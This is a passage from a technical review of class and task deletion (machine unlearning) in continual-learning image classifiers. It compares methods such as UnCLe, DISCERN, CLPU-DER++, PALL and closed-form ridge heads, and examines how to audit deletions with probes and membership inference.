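| Deletion method | CIFAR-100: retained / deleted | Five data sets: retained / deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise at every step (UnCLe) | 62.7% / 10.0% | 94.1% / 10.0% |
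| The same noise throughout | 21.8% / 10.4% | 83.0% / 10.9% |
| Shrinking the generated weights | 62.8% / 34.4% | 94.3% / 26.1% |
| Replacing the embedding with a random one | 60.2% / 20.7% | 94.5% / 80.9% |
| Leaving it to catastrophic forgetting | 60.5% / 62.8% | 94.6% / 96.7% |

Shrinking the weights has the same average gradient as fresh noise but deleted much less. Making all weights ten times smaller shrinks the logits but mostly keeps their order, so the classifier still picks the right class. Noise probably works better because it also scrambles the weights relative to one another.

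The last row is a warning about deletion by neglect, on which mnemonic codes depend. In a hypernetwork, tasks without protection survived almost undamaged.

Most of the knowledge of a task is in $\phi$, although the task's embedding is also a trace because it comes from the task's data. With a random embedding in place of the deleted ones, the hypernetwork still produced a classifier that was 81% accurate on the deleted tasks across the five data sets. This model scored 50.25% on a membership inference test, where 50% is chance, so a good score on that test can't show that UnCLe has deleted a task. After a deletion, the operator also has to destroy the frozen copy $\phi^*$, which can regenerate the deleted classifier from the old embedding.

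As printed, the sum in the learning loss covers all earlier tasks, including deleted ones. If the code does the same, it keeps the weights generated for deleted tasks near zero, which helps prevent the model from recovering those tasks. The operator would then have to keep the deleted tasks' embeddings.

UnCLe protected the retained tasks well. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on those tasks was 62.7%, compared with 62.9% for retraining an ordinary network. Each deletion changed the accuracy of other tasks by only 0.6 points on average, compared with 7.5 to 33 points for the six unlearning methods paired with DER++. On the five data sets, a baseline that is evidently the mnemonic-code method had an accuracy of only 31.8% on retained tasks.

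The hypernetwork method can delete only whole tasks, as Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge. Each embedding produces one classifier for ten classes, so turning that classifier's weights to noise destroys all ten. Nothing in the hypernetwork's input corresponds to a single class. To delete "truck" but keep "bus" from the same task, an operator could delete the task and relearn the other nine classes, but that requires their images. Training the hypernetwork to generate the old classifier without its "truck" row would need no images, but it would only amount to an output mask.

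If every class had its own task, each classifier would have only one possible answer, and the model would need some other way to decide which classifier to use for an unlabelled image.

### DISCERN: synthetic features from stored statistics

*DISCERN* describes a method for sequences that only delete classes. Before the first deletion request, the method runs the training images through the model and fits a probability distribution to the features of each class. The operator can then discard the images of the retained classes. For each request, the method draws 1,000 synthetic feature vectors from the retained classes' distributions and feeds them straight into the output layer. It still needs images of the class to be deleted, which pass through the whole network.

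For successive deletions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{synthetic } (h,c)}{\text{mean}}\big[-\log p_c(h)\big] + \underset{\text{deleted } x}{\text{mean}}\Big[\sum_{c\ \text{retained}} \tilde{p}_c(x)\log \tilde{p}_c(x)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the softmax over all classes and $\tilde{p}$ the softmax over retained classes only. The first term is cross-entropy on the synthetic features. The second is lowest when a deleted image gives all retained classes the same probability.

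Only the first term contains the deleted class's logit, and every synthetic feature lowers that logit. In tests that deleted a single class, raising the number of synthetic features from 100 to 10,000 cut accuracy on that class from 28.4% to 4.3%, but also cut accuracy on the retained classes from 82.9% to 76.3%. In UniCLUN, by contrast, a larger buffer often left more of the deleted class in the model.

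The shape of the distributions matters too. PASS, an earlier method for learning new classes, stores each class's average feature vector and adds equal Gaussian noise in all directions. DISCERN chooses among five families of distributions for each class. In the two vision transformers it tested, features lay close to a sphere and clustered around one direction per class. For CIFAR-100, it modeled the features' directions with the von Mises–Fisher distribution and their lengths with a separate model. The von Mises–Fisher density at a unit vector $u$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u}$, where $\mu$ is the average direction and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the features cluster around it.

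This choice lowered accuracy on deleted classes by 8.6 points and raised accuracy on retained classes by 4.1 points compared with using a Gaussian for every class, averaged over sequences of twenty deletions. The Gaussian did better for single deletions with the same loss.

The main test deleted twenty CIFAR-100 classes one at a time. The table gives final accuracy on retained and deleted classes, averaged over ten runs. The two comparison methods use only images of the class they are deleting. Random labelling trains the model on wrong labels for those images, and DELETE trains it on the old model's output with the deleted class masked.

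| Network | DISCERN | Random labelling | DELETE | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.3% / 18.2% | 65.2% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 0.1% | 86.3% / 0% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 75.1% / 0.1% | 36.3% / 0.0% | 11.8% / 0.0% | 86.8% / 0% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 26.9% / 0.1% | 35.4% / 1.1% | 18.6% / 9.6% | 81.8% / 0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S (convolutional) | 1.0% / 1.0% | 48.7% / 5.7% | 3.7% / 0.6% | 86.5% / 0% |

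The result for Swin-T is impressive. For ViT-B/16, *DISCERN* reports the best score of any approximate method, but that score weights retention and deletion equally. Accuracy on the deleted classes was 2.7% after five deletions, 10.2% after ten and 18.2% after twenty, compared with about 1% by chance, which is too high to satisfy an erasure request. On the convolutional networks, the method failed to preserve the retained classes. A different deletion loss raised retained accuracy on EfficientNetV2-S to 41.8%, less than half the figure for retraining.

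A weakness in the design may explain part of this. Each request trains the output layer and the last stage of the layers below it, but the synthetic features enter after that stage, so only the deletion loss acts on it. Without a loss to hold them in place, the retained classes' features drift away from the stored distributions, which the method never updates.

Of the three substitutes, stored statistics also keep the clearest trace of the data. *DISCERN* rules out distributions that place a small bump on every training example, because such distributions would let someone reconstruct the features. An average over 500 pictures of buses reveals little about any one picture, but in face recognition a class is a person, and the average feature vector of someone's photographs can serve as a template for recognising them. When that person's class is deleted, the operator has to delete their statistics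 too. The statistics of the people whose classes are kept may be personal data, much as their photographs were.

### What DISCERN would need to learn new classes

PASS already replays synthetic features of old classes while it learns new ones. A version that also handles deletion would add output rows for the new classes, train them on the new images, and mix in synthetic features of only the retained classes. After training, it would fit distributions to the new classes and then discard their images. The softmax should still include the deleted classes' rows so that training keeps pushing their logits down.

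Drift is again the harder problem. Suppose the stored average for "bus" is $(3, 0)$, and learning new classes changes the network so that bus images now have features averaging $(2, 2)$. Synthetic features around $(3, 0)$ then train the output layer to recognize buses where they no longer appear. Without old images, the operator can't measure the new average.

Freezing everything below the output layer would avoid this drift, but the model would have to learn new classes using its existing features. Distillation on the new images could slow the drift, as could the self-supervised training in PASS, which encourages features that transfer to later classes. For its own deletion sequences, *DISCERN* proposes updating the distributions or injecting synthetic features before the trainable stage. Neither proposal has been tested, and a joint method would need one of them even more.

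### Does a deep network need real retained data?

Rachapudi and colleagues argue that retained data are "fundamentally unavoidable" for unlearning in deep networks. Training adjusts every weight using both the retained and the deleted data. They argue that disentangling their effects afterwards requires the retained data, unless the network has separate pathways.

They allow an exception for convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Suppose a linear classifier has reached the minimum of such a loss. There, the summed gradients of the retained and deleted data cancel, so $g_r = -g_f$, and the deleted data alone reveal the retained gradient. One Newton step towards the retrained classifier is then

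$$w' = w - H_r^{-1} g_r = w + H_r^{-1} g_f.$$

The only missing quantity is $H_r$, the curvature of the loss on the retained data, which one existing method estimates from the deleted data. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so a single update using $H_r$ may end far from the retrained model. Rachapudi and colleagues conclude that this approach is not viable for transformers and ResNets.

That shows why one method doesn't carry over, but not that every other method must fail. The rest of the argument is a survey of existing methods, and it stretches the definition of retained data. The paper first defines the buffer as a subset of the real training data, then counts mnemonic codes and task embeddings as dependence on it, even though a mnemonic code is a random colour grid, not a training image. If anything that helps preserve old classes counts, the old model's weights would count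 too, which makes the claim hard to dispute but uninformative.

The paper's own results cast some doubt on the narrower reading, that the learner needs real images. Over its six CIFAR-100 requests, retained accuracy averaged 72.6% for BID-LoRA, which uses a buffer, and 72.0% for UnCLe, which was designed to work without one. The paper doesn't explain how it adapted UnCLe to this test, so the comparison is weak evidence. UnCLe also generates a separate classifier for each task, so it arguably falls under the exception for separate pathways.

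DELETE is a better counterexample, because it works on ordinary networks and stores nothing about the retained classes except the old model. In *DISCERN*'s tests, it removed twenty CIFAR-100 classes at once, leaving at most 0.5% accuracy on them. On all four networks, accuracy on the retained classes was only 1.6 to 3.4 points lower than with retraining. Real data from the retained classes are therefore not always necessary for a single deletion, at least when most of the network stays frozen.

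DELETE ruined all four models when the same twenty deletions came one by one. Small errors that do little harm after a single request seem to build up when nothing corrects them, so Rachapudi and colleagues may be right in practice about long sequences. Testing this would require running a method such as DISCERN twice over the same sequence, once with synthetic features and once with the same number of real retained images. The obvious test for BID-LoRA is to run it with an empty buffer. Rachapudi and colleagues tested buffers only down to 10% and list 0% as future work, while Vahedifar and colleagues tried their own joint method with little or no older data.

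## When can a class be deleted exactly?

Most of the methods described so far, including UnCLe, push a model away from the deleted data and then measure how much of it remains. A few designs promise that nothing remains. This is exact deletion, which gives the same distribution of models as training without the deleted data. For a sequence of requests, the condition of Liu and colleagues is, in simplified notation,

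$$R(\theta_{t-1},\ \text{delete } k)\ \overset{d}{=}\ A(\theta_0,\ \text{the remaining learning requests, in order}),$$

where $A$ is the learning procedure, $R$ the deletion procedure and $\theta_0$ the starting weights.

Exactness is relative to $A$ and the starting weights $\theta_0$, so exact deletion doesn't remove what $\theta_0$ already contains. The equation covers only the weights, so an operator has to clear buffers, masks and backup copies separately. Liu and colleagues also allow a definition of exactness that compares only outputs, for cases where outsiders can query the model but can't inspect it.

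A model can also be free of the deleted data without matching the retrain reference. For example, resetting the whole network after every deletion and retraining it on the buffers of the retained tasks removes the deleted data completely, but the model loses much of what it had learned from the retained tasks. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and a buffer of 500 images. Accuracy on the retained tasks was 34.5%, compared with 73.2% for a separate network per task.

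Because gradient training mixes the influence of all its data, the exact designs keep each task's or class's contribution separate from the start. (Certified approximate deletion instead accepts some remaining influence and puts a bound on it.)

### CLPU-DER++: one network for each temporary task

CLPU-DER++, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each temporary task its own network. The idea comes from SISA, an earlier method that trains separate models on separate parts of a data set and retrains only the affected one. With each request, the user states whether a task is permanent or temporary, or asks for its deletion. There are four cases:

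1. For a new permanent task, the main network learns it with DER++, replaying examples of earlier tasks.
2. For a temporary task, the method copies the main network and trains only the copy on the new data.
3. If the user makes a temporary task permanent, the method distils the copy into the main network and then discards the copy.
4. If the user deletes a temporary task, the method discards the copy and the task's buffer.

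The main network never trains on a temporary task, so it needs no change when the task goes.

This guarantee depends on what the main network replays. In the printed algorithm, it replays the buffers of all tasks the system holds, including temporary ones. In the paper's test, task 4 is permanent and arrives while tasks 2 and 3 are temporary, so the main network would train on images from task 2 while learning task 4. Discarding task 2's copy later would not undo that training. In the text, the merge uses the buffers of "fully remembered" tasks, so the main network is presumably meant to replay only permanent ones. Temporary copies need the same restriction, or one could train on another's data.

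Liu and colleagues tested the method on five CIFAR-100 tasks of twenty classes each and deleted two of the tasks. As in their digits test, they compared outputs on the deleted tasks by Jensen–Shannon distance. Models that had never learned these tasks differed from one another by 0.22 on average, and models that had deleted them differed by 0.21 from models that had never learned them. For DER++ adapted for deletion, the corresponding distances were 0.31 and 0.70. Accuracy on the retained tasks was 63.9% for CLPU-DER++ and 66.7% for DER++. Some of that difference comes from merging, because distillation rarely recovers everything the copy had learned.

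Temporary tasks benefit from permanent ones. Starting each copy from random weights instead of the main network's weights lowered accuracy to 61.5%. But the main network learns nothing from a temporary task unless the user makes that task permanent.

The largest drawback is that the operator must mark temporary tasks in advance, because the method cannot remove a task once it is in the main network. An operator who has to honour any erasure request must therefore mark every task as temporary, which turns the design into a collection of separate networks. Özdenizci and colleagues report that ten such networks for CIFAR-100 take 813 MB, compared with 81 MB for one. The method also deletes only whole tasks, so to drop "truck" from a task of twenty classes, the operator would have to train a new copy on the other nineteen.

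### PALL: many tasks inside one network

Özdenizci and colleagues designed PALL ("privacy-aware lifelong learning") to make every task deletable without storing a separate network for each. All tasks share one network of fixed size, and each task uses a small part of it.

To learn a task, PALL gives every weight an importance score. In each layer, the weights with the largest scores, for example the top 10%, form the task's subnetwork. Training adjusts the scores and the weights together, but a mask freezes all weights that earlier tasks use. A new task can include frozen weights in its subnetwork and benefit from what they encode, but it can't change them, so learning it causes no catastrophic forgetting.

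Weights may enter and leave the subnetwork during training, so the task's images still affect some weights that end up unused. After training on the task, PALL replaces all unused weights with new random values. It then stores the list of selected weights and a few of the task's images with their logits.

To delete a task, PALL resets every weight that the task trained. Later tasks may have relied on some of those weights, so PALL retrains only the ones they use, for 50 steps, on the later tasks' stored images with the same loss as DER++. It then discards the deleted task's images and its list of weights. If PALL later deletes a task whose images it used for retraining, it resets the retrained weights again.

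The repair affects about 4% of the network's weights on CIFAR-10, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it raised retained accuracy after three deletions from 70.2% to 72.4%. The largest loss that any deletion caused on a single task averaged 2.2 points with the repair and 5.3 without it.

The next table shows retained accuracy after three deletions and the model's largest size, excluding buffers. Testing was task-incremental, and accuracies are averages over twenty random sequences.

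| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALL | 94.3%, 49 MB | 72.4%, 107 MB | 62.1%, 34 MB |
| A separate network per task | 95.2%, 213 MB | 73.2%, 813 MB | 61.7%, 413 MB |
| Winning Subnetworks | 94.2%, 49 MB | 73.6%, 107 MB | 63.7%, 34 MB |

PALL builds on the continual learner Winning Subnetworks. In this comparison, Winning Subnetworks deleted a task by discarding the task's list of weights and leaving the weights unchanged. Its accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-100 tasks was still 51.5%, where chance is 10%.

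PALL is nearly as accurate as separate networks and much smaller, but it loses accuracy over many deletions. When Özdenizci and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet into 100 tasks of two classes, PALL's retained accuracy was 86.1% with three deletions and 79.8% with fifty, while separate networks stayed at about 87%. PALL can also be slow to train because it has to mask individual weights. An epoch on the CIFAR-100 network took 31 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary training, although the difference was small on a vision transformer.

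### Why PALL's deletion is not strictly exact

Özdenizci and colleagues adopt the strict definition, but PALL ensures a weaker property. None of the remaining weights were trained on the deleted images, though some were trained alongside weights that were.

Suppose a model's output is $(w_1+w_2)\,x$. Training on task 1 sets $w_1$ to 2. Task 2 requires $w_1+w_2=5$, so training on it reuses $w_1$ and sets $w_2$ to 3. When someone deletes task 1, PALL resets $w_1$ to a random value, say 0.1. The repair then retrains $w_1$ with $w_2$ frozen at 3. Task 2 works again only when $w_1$ is 2, so the repair restores the value that PALL had deleted. Training on task 2 alone would have adjusted both weights and might have reached 2.4 and 2.6.

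Many combinations of weights in a real network give similar outputs, so repair need not restore the old values. Özdenizci and colleagues found that repaired weights differed from their old values by 0.002 on average on the two CIFAR data sets and by 0.021 on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are hard to interpret without the typical size of a weight, which the paper doesn't give. A repaired weight can also differ from its old value and still depend on it. The stored logits also depend on the old values, because the network computed them with the deleted task's weights in place.

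PALL meets the strict definition if the deleted task is the most recent one, because the reset then undoes the last step. For older tasks, nobody has shown whether an attacker could learn anything useful from what remains. The paper's results give other methods' accuracy on the deleted tasks, but for PALL they give the word "exact" instead.

Subnetworks that share no weights avoid this problem and need no repair. In a comparison by Özdenizci and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, these subnetworks reached 71.2% accuracy with 40 tasks and 83.8% with 100 tasks, while PALL, which shares weights, reached 72.1% and 86.1%. Sharing weights added only 0.9 and 2.3 points in these tests, a small benefit for someone who needs a strict guarantee.

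In both versions, the network can run out of free weights. Later tasks in PALL can then only recombine frozen weights until a deletion frees some. PALL also requires a task label for each image, and it can't delete just one class from a task.

### Stored units instead of trained layers

A probabilistic neural network, a design from 1990, makes single classes easy to remove because it barely trains at all. It stores each training example as a unit with a centre $c_j$, and the unit responds to an input $x$ with

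$$h_j(x) = e^{-\|x-c_j\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

A unit's response is 1 if the input equals its stored example and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the radius $\sigma$. The network adds up the responses of each class's units and predicts the class with the highest total. The operator deletes "truck" by removing its units. If the operator also recomputes $\sigma$ from the remaining examples, the network is the same as if it had stored only those examples, so the deletion is exact.

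Storing every example takes a lot of memory. *Automatic Construction of Pattern Classifiers Capable of Continuous Incremental Learning and Unlearning* (Hoya and Morita, 2025) proposes a more compact version, which adds a unit only if the network misclassifies a new example. Otherwise, it moves the most active unit of the correct class halfway towards the example. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this cut the number of units from 60,000 to 3,684 and lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 94.9%.

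Deletion is not exact in the compact version, for a reason similar to PALL's. Suppose inputs have one dimension, and the network has a bus unit at 0 and a truck unit at 3. A new bus arrives at 2. The truck unit is closer, so the network misclassifies the bus and adds a second bus unit at 2. If it had never learned trucks, it would have classified the bus correctly and moved the first bus unit to 1. After "truck" is deleted, the network has bus units at 0 and 2, while a retrained one has a single unit at 1. Individual examples are even harder to delete, because many exist only as small shifts in a unit's centre.

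Hoya and Morita tested repeated deletion and relearning on seven small data sets. In each of four rounds, they deleted up to half of the classes and then relearned them from the original data. Final accuracy was close to the starting value on five data sets and considerably lower on spoken letters and satellite data. The full network would have returned to exactly the same state, since it would hold the same examples as before. The paper does not compare its networks with ones retrained without the deleted classes.

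Both versions compare raw inputs instead of learning their own features. This works for centred digits but works poorly for photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. The units of retained classes also contain training examples, or averages of them, in readable form, so anyone who obtains the model can read them.

### Subtracting a class from a closed-form classifier

The order of the data causes the problem in both PALL and the compact network, because what the model learned earlier affects how it learns later examples. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *ACU*, use a classifier for which the order makes no difference. They freeze a pretrained network and fit only the output layer, using squared error instead of cross-entropy:

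$$\min_W\ \sum_i \|y_i - W h_i\|^2 + \gamma\,\|W\|^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the features of image $i$, $y_i$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and $W$ has one row per class. The second term, with $\gamma > 0$, keeps the weights small. This is ridge regression, and it has a solution in closed form. Setting the gradient to zero gives $W(G+\gamma I) = Q$, and therefore

$$W = Q\,(G+\gamma I)^{-1}, \qquad G=\sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad Q=\sum_i y_i h_i^\top.$$

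Row $c$ of $Q$ is the sum of the features of all images in class $c$. $G$ records how features occur together across all classes. Fitting the classifier requires nothing from the images beyond these two running sums, so the operator can discard the images after adding their terms. Adding the terms for new classes gives the same result as fitting all the data at once, so the output layer has no catastrophic forgetting.

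Deletion subtracts the terms of the deleted images, $G_f$ and $Q_f$:

$$W' = (Q-Q_f)\,(G-G_f+\gamma I)^{-1}.$$

The sums now contain only the terms of the retained images, so $W'$ is the classifier one would get by fitting those images from scratch. Because $\gamma$ is positive, there is only one best solution and no randomness in reaching it. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) points out that equal distributions then means equal weights. The paper adds the practical condition that an image must have the same features at deletion as at learning. Random elements such as dropout must therefore be off, or the operator must keep the original features. Random cropping of the training images would also change the features.

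In an example with a single feature and $\gamma = 1$, two buses have feature values 1 and 2, a car has −2, and two trucks have 1 and 3. The squares add up to 19, so $G+\gamma = 20$. Without the trucks, $G+\gamma = 10$.

| | Bus weight | Car weight | Truck weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five images | 3/20 = 0.15 | −2/20 = −0.10 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Trucks subtracted | 3/10 = 0.30 | −2/10 = −0.20 | – |

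Retraining gives the same answer, because the loss for the bus weight $w$ on the three remaining images, $(1-w)^2+(1-2w)^2+(2w)^2+w^2$, is lowest at $w = 0.30$. An output mask would have removed only the truck weight and left the bus weight at 0.15. The truck images had kept the bus weight low because training also pushed the bus logit toward 0 on them.

Tang and colleagues store $W$ and the inverse $T = (G+\gamma I)^{-1}$ instead of the sums. A standard matrix identity gives the new inverse $T'$ from the old one and the deleted features. The new weights are then

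$$W' = W + \sum_{i\ \text{deleted}} (W h_i - y_i)\,h_i^\top\, T'.$$

The bracket is the old classifier's error on a deleted image, so images it fitted perfectly need no correction. In the example, the bus weight becomes $0.15 + (0.15 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 3)/10 = 0.30$. The update requires the images being deleted but none of the retained ones.

In the CIFAR-100 test, deleting 10,000 of 40,000 training images took 13 seconds in total when split into 25 requests and 18 seconds when split into 50. After deletion, the model differed from the retrained classifier by 0.00 on every measure, including weights, accuracy and membership inference. Deleting 25 whole classes took less than 15 seconds. Tang and colleagues report that this is more than 10,000 times faster than retraining, but the retraining time they use, 1.5 hours per request, appears to be for training a whole network. Refitting only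 the output layer from saved features would take far less time.

Exact deletion doesn't protect the deleted data from someone who has both the old and new versions of $W$ and $T$, because they can compute $Q = W T^{-1}$ for each version. If a request deletes a single image, the difference between the old and new $Q$ is that image's features, in the row of its class. The operator therefore has to destroy the old version. Tang and colleagues argue that $T$ can't reveal the original data because it compresses many images into one matrix, but this doesn't hold for the difference between two versions.

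The method's main limitation is that the features can never change. If the frozen network gives two new species of beetle nearly identical features, more pictures won't help the classifier separate them. Tang and colleagues can expand the features with a fixed random projection, but this doesn't recover details the network has discarded.

### What if the pretrained network already knew the class?

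The frozen network is part of $\theta_0$, so the retrain reference contains it too. If the network learned truck features during pretraining, deleting "truck" from the output layer is exact but, like an output mask, leaves those features in place. Adding the terms for some new truck pictures to the sums would restore a working truck classifier.

This applies to the tests by Tang and colleagues, who trained the base network on 10,000 images from the CIFAR training set and the classifier on the other 40,000. If they drew the 10,000 at random, the base network for CIFAR-100 had seen about a hundred labelled pictures of every class before the first deletion request. The difference of 0.00 doesn't measure that knowledge, because both models in the comparison have it. Tang and colleagues name the frozen network as the method's main limitation and leave any changes to the network to its provider.

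How much this matters depends on the reason for the deletion. If the face-recognition network at the office gate was pretrained on public pictures that don't include the staff, subtracting a departing employee's photographs removes all their influence and fully meets the erasure request. The network could learn that face again from a new picture, as it could any stranger's. If the company had pretrained the network on its own staff photographs, the same subtraction would leave part of their influence in place, and calling it exact would be misleading.

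If the aim is to remove an ability, however, such as recognising a certain kind of object, exact deletion from the output layer achieves little, even when the pretraining images came from an entirely separate source.

One could afterwards remove the class from the frozen network's layers with a method such as GS-LoRA, but that deletion would only be approximate. It would also change the features of every image, so $G$ and $Q$ would go out of date, as DISCERN's stored statistics do. Pretraining without the class would solve the problem, but the operator would have to know beforehand which classes might have to be deleted, as CLPU-DER++ also requires. The problem does not arise in PALL's experiments because the network starts from random weights, but it then has to learn all its features from the tasks themselves.

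## How can one tell whether the class has left the model?

Exact unlearning methods guarantee deletion by design. With all other methods, researchers have to test the model afterwards, usually by measuring its accuracy on the deleted classes. But an output mask brings that accuracy to zero without changing any weights. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) compares such a mask with retraining and several deletion methods. The table gives its results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five single-class deletions.

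| | Retained classes | Deleted class |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Retraining | 90.7% | 0% |
| Output mask | 90.9% | 0% |
| Random labels | 90.4% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 81.6% | 0% |

The mask is as good as retraining by these two numbers. It also scored 0% on the deleted classes in all the other combinations of network and data set tested.

Even methods that change the weights can have much the same effect as a mask. The output layer usually adds a constant, the bias, to each class's logit. Suppose a photograph of a truck gets logits of 6 for "truck", 3 for "bus" and 1 for "car". Lowering the truck bias by 5 reduces its logit to 1, so the model answers "bus", although its features are unchanged. Hatami and colleagues found that several methods pushed the bias of the deleted class far below zero. A negative bias doesn't prove that the deletion is fake, since retraining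 produces one too, but low accuracy on the deleted class can come from the bias alone.

### Traces below the output layer

One way to look deeper is to train a simple classifier, a linear probe, on the features of a single layer. If the probe can tell trucks from everything else, the layer still separates them. Hatami and colleagues turned this into a score for each layer:

$$S = \big(\text{AUC}_{\text{before}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{after}}\big) - \big(\text{Acc}_{\text{before}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{after}}\big).$$

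AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the probe ranks a random image of the deleted class above a random retained one, so guessing gives 50%. The first bracket measures how much harder the deleted class has become to pick out, and the second measures how much accuracy a probe has lost on the retained classes. If the AUC falls from 98% to 80% and the accuracy from 90% to 88%, the score is 18 − 2 = 16 points. An output mask scores zero at every layer because it doesn't change any features. When Hatami and colleagues deleted cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative scores.

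The score should match that of a network retrained without the deleted class, rather than be as high as possible, because a network trained without trucks can still separate them to some degree using wheels and windows it learned from buses. Hatami and colleagues also compared the distances between images in the deepest layer with those in a retrained network. When existing methods deleted "frog", they either kept frogs too distinct or distorted the distances among the retained classes.

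Their own method, DAMP, tries to remove these traces one layer at a time. It averages the features of each class, then takes the average of the deleted class and subtracts whatever part a combination of the retained averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction $q$ specific to the deleted class. DAMP then changes the weights $W$ of the next layer to

$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, q q^\top).$$

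With $\alpha = 1$, the next layer no longer responds to anything along $q$. The method uses a larger $\alpha$ where a probe separates the class well and in deeper layers, because early layers detect edges and colours that all classes need.

For example, let the average features be $(1, 0, 0)$ for buses, $(0, 1, 0)$ for cars and $(0.6, 0.3, 0.8)$ for trucks. Combinations of the bus and car averages can produce any values in the first two positions, so $q = (0, 0, 1)$. After the change, the next layer treats the average truck as $(0.6, 0.3, 0)$, which is closest to the average bus. A retrained network would probably also mistake it for a bus.

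DAMP reached 0% accuracy on the deleted classes in every test and usually kept accuracy on the retained classes close to that of retraining. The worst exception was the small network on Tiny ImageNet, where deleting 5% of the classes at once left retained accuracy at 35%, against 55% for retraining. The method uses only class averages, so it can miss a class whose images form several clusters.

For a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues added 3.0 to every $\alpha$, a setting that undermines the idea of removal. By the formula, $\alpha = 3.5$ multiplies the layer's response along $q$ by −2.5, so the response is stronger than before and has the opposite sign. A probe could use this reversed signal just as well.

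Another experiment deleted nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. When deletion used random labels, accuracy on the newest deleted class was 0% after every round, but average accuracy over all deleted classes was 45% after two rounds and 78% after nine. Since the second class was at 0% after the second round, the first must have been back at 89%. A recovery this complete suggests that the second round trained on the first class as if it were retained. The paper's summary score does not reflect this recovery because it matches retained accuracy multiplied by the error rate on only the newest deleted class. To detect such recoveries, an audit has to retest every class deleted earlier.

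### Agreement with the retrain reference

Vahedifar and colleagues compare a model with the retrain reference by accuracy on the deleted data, KL divergence between the two models' outputs on the same images, and KL divergence between histograms of their weights. The histogram comparison is the weakest, because shuffling all the weights in a network leaves the histogram unchanged but stops the network from working. Outputs are more informative because they show which wrong answers the model gives and how confidently. But a divergence is only meaningful when compared with the normal difference between two retrained models, which Liu and colleagues measured for their digits test.

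Comparing accuracy with the reference is most useful for subclasses, where the right value isn't zero. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted one fine class from a broader CIFAR-100 class and kept the broader label:

| Accuracy on the deleted subclass | Small network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 77% | 80% |
| Retraining | 23% | 24% |
| Bad teacher | 17% | 17% |
| UniCLUN | 36% | 45% |
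| SalUn | 38% | 42% |
| LwU | 50% | 74% |

LwU, their own joint method, resets weights that matter only to the deleted data. A subclass relies on almost the same weights as the rest of its class, so LwU has very little to reset.

The timing of the test also matters. When LwU's repair undid the subclass deletion in the five-task sequence, accuracy on the subclass rose from 34.7% to 75.7%. It must have passed through 56%, the retrained models' average, and a model tested at that moment would have appeared to match them perfectly. An auditor should therefore test the finished model, and test it again after later training.

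### Membership inference on average

The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a picture was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a single threshold. An attack that does no better than chance scores 50%.

This attack can miss a class that the model still recognises. Vahedifar and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and deleted one class in the middle of the sequence. They also tested versions of LwU with parts removed, some of which still recognised 96% of the deleted class. The attack scored between 48% and 53% on every version, probably because it looks for differences between training pictures and other pictures. A model that has learned trucks well classifies both with high confidence, so the attack finds no difference.

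A single threshold also doesn't account for how hard each picture is to classify. A model may give a typical picture of a bus 99% confidence without having trained on it, and give an unusual one 90% only because it trained on it. An attacker using a 95% threshold would wrongly conclude that the model trained on the first picture and not the second.

### U-LiRA: one test for each picture

U-LiRA, which Vahedifar and colleagues take from earlier work by Hayes and colleagues, judges each picture by its own standard. It needs shadow models, which are extra models that the auditor trains in order to learn what a deletion normally looks like. The test has four steps:

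1. Train 16 shadow models on different selections of the data, so that each deleted picture is in the training data of exactly eight.
2. Run the deletion method on every shadow model.
3. For each picture, record the confidence $\phi = \log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$ of all 16 models, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ be the average for the eight models that learned the picture and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ the average for the other eight.
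4. Compare the confidence of the model under test with both averages.

The comparison assumes that confidence follows a normal distribution around each average. Eight values are too few to estimate a separate spread for every picture, so all pictures share one spread $\sigma$. The score is then the log-likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{(\phi-\mu_{\text{out}})^2 - (\phi-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

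Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, so $\phi = 4.6$. With $\mu_{\text{in}} = 4$, $\mu_{\text{out}} = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the score is 3.2, which means this confidence is about 25 times as likely if the model once learned the picture as if it never did. If a method makes models unusually unsure about deleted pictures, $\mu_{\text{in}}$ is below $\mu_{\text{out}}$, and low confidence reveals the deletion instead.

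The auditor computes the same scores for a retrained model. An AUC of 50% means the scores do not distinguish the two models, and 100% means they always do. Because an AUC is an average, it can be near 50% even when an attacker can identify a few pictures with near certainty. Vahedifar and colleagues therefore also report the share of deleted pictures that the attack finds at a 1% false-alarm rate.

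The U-LiRA attack found traces of deleted classes in models that had zero accuracy on them. After LwU deleted a class from the small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on that class was 0%, but the attack had an AUC of 73% and found 32% of the deleted pictures at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its AUC was 53% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about 61% with both networks on CIFAR-100.

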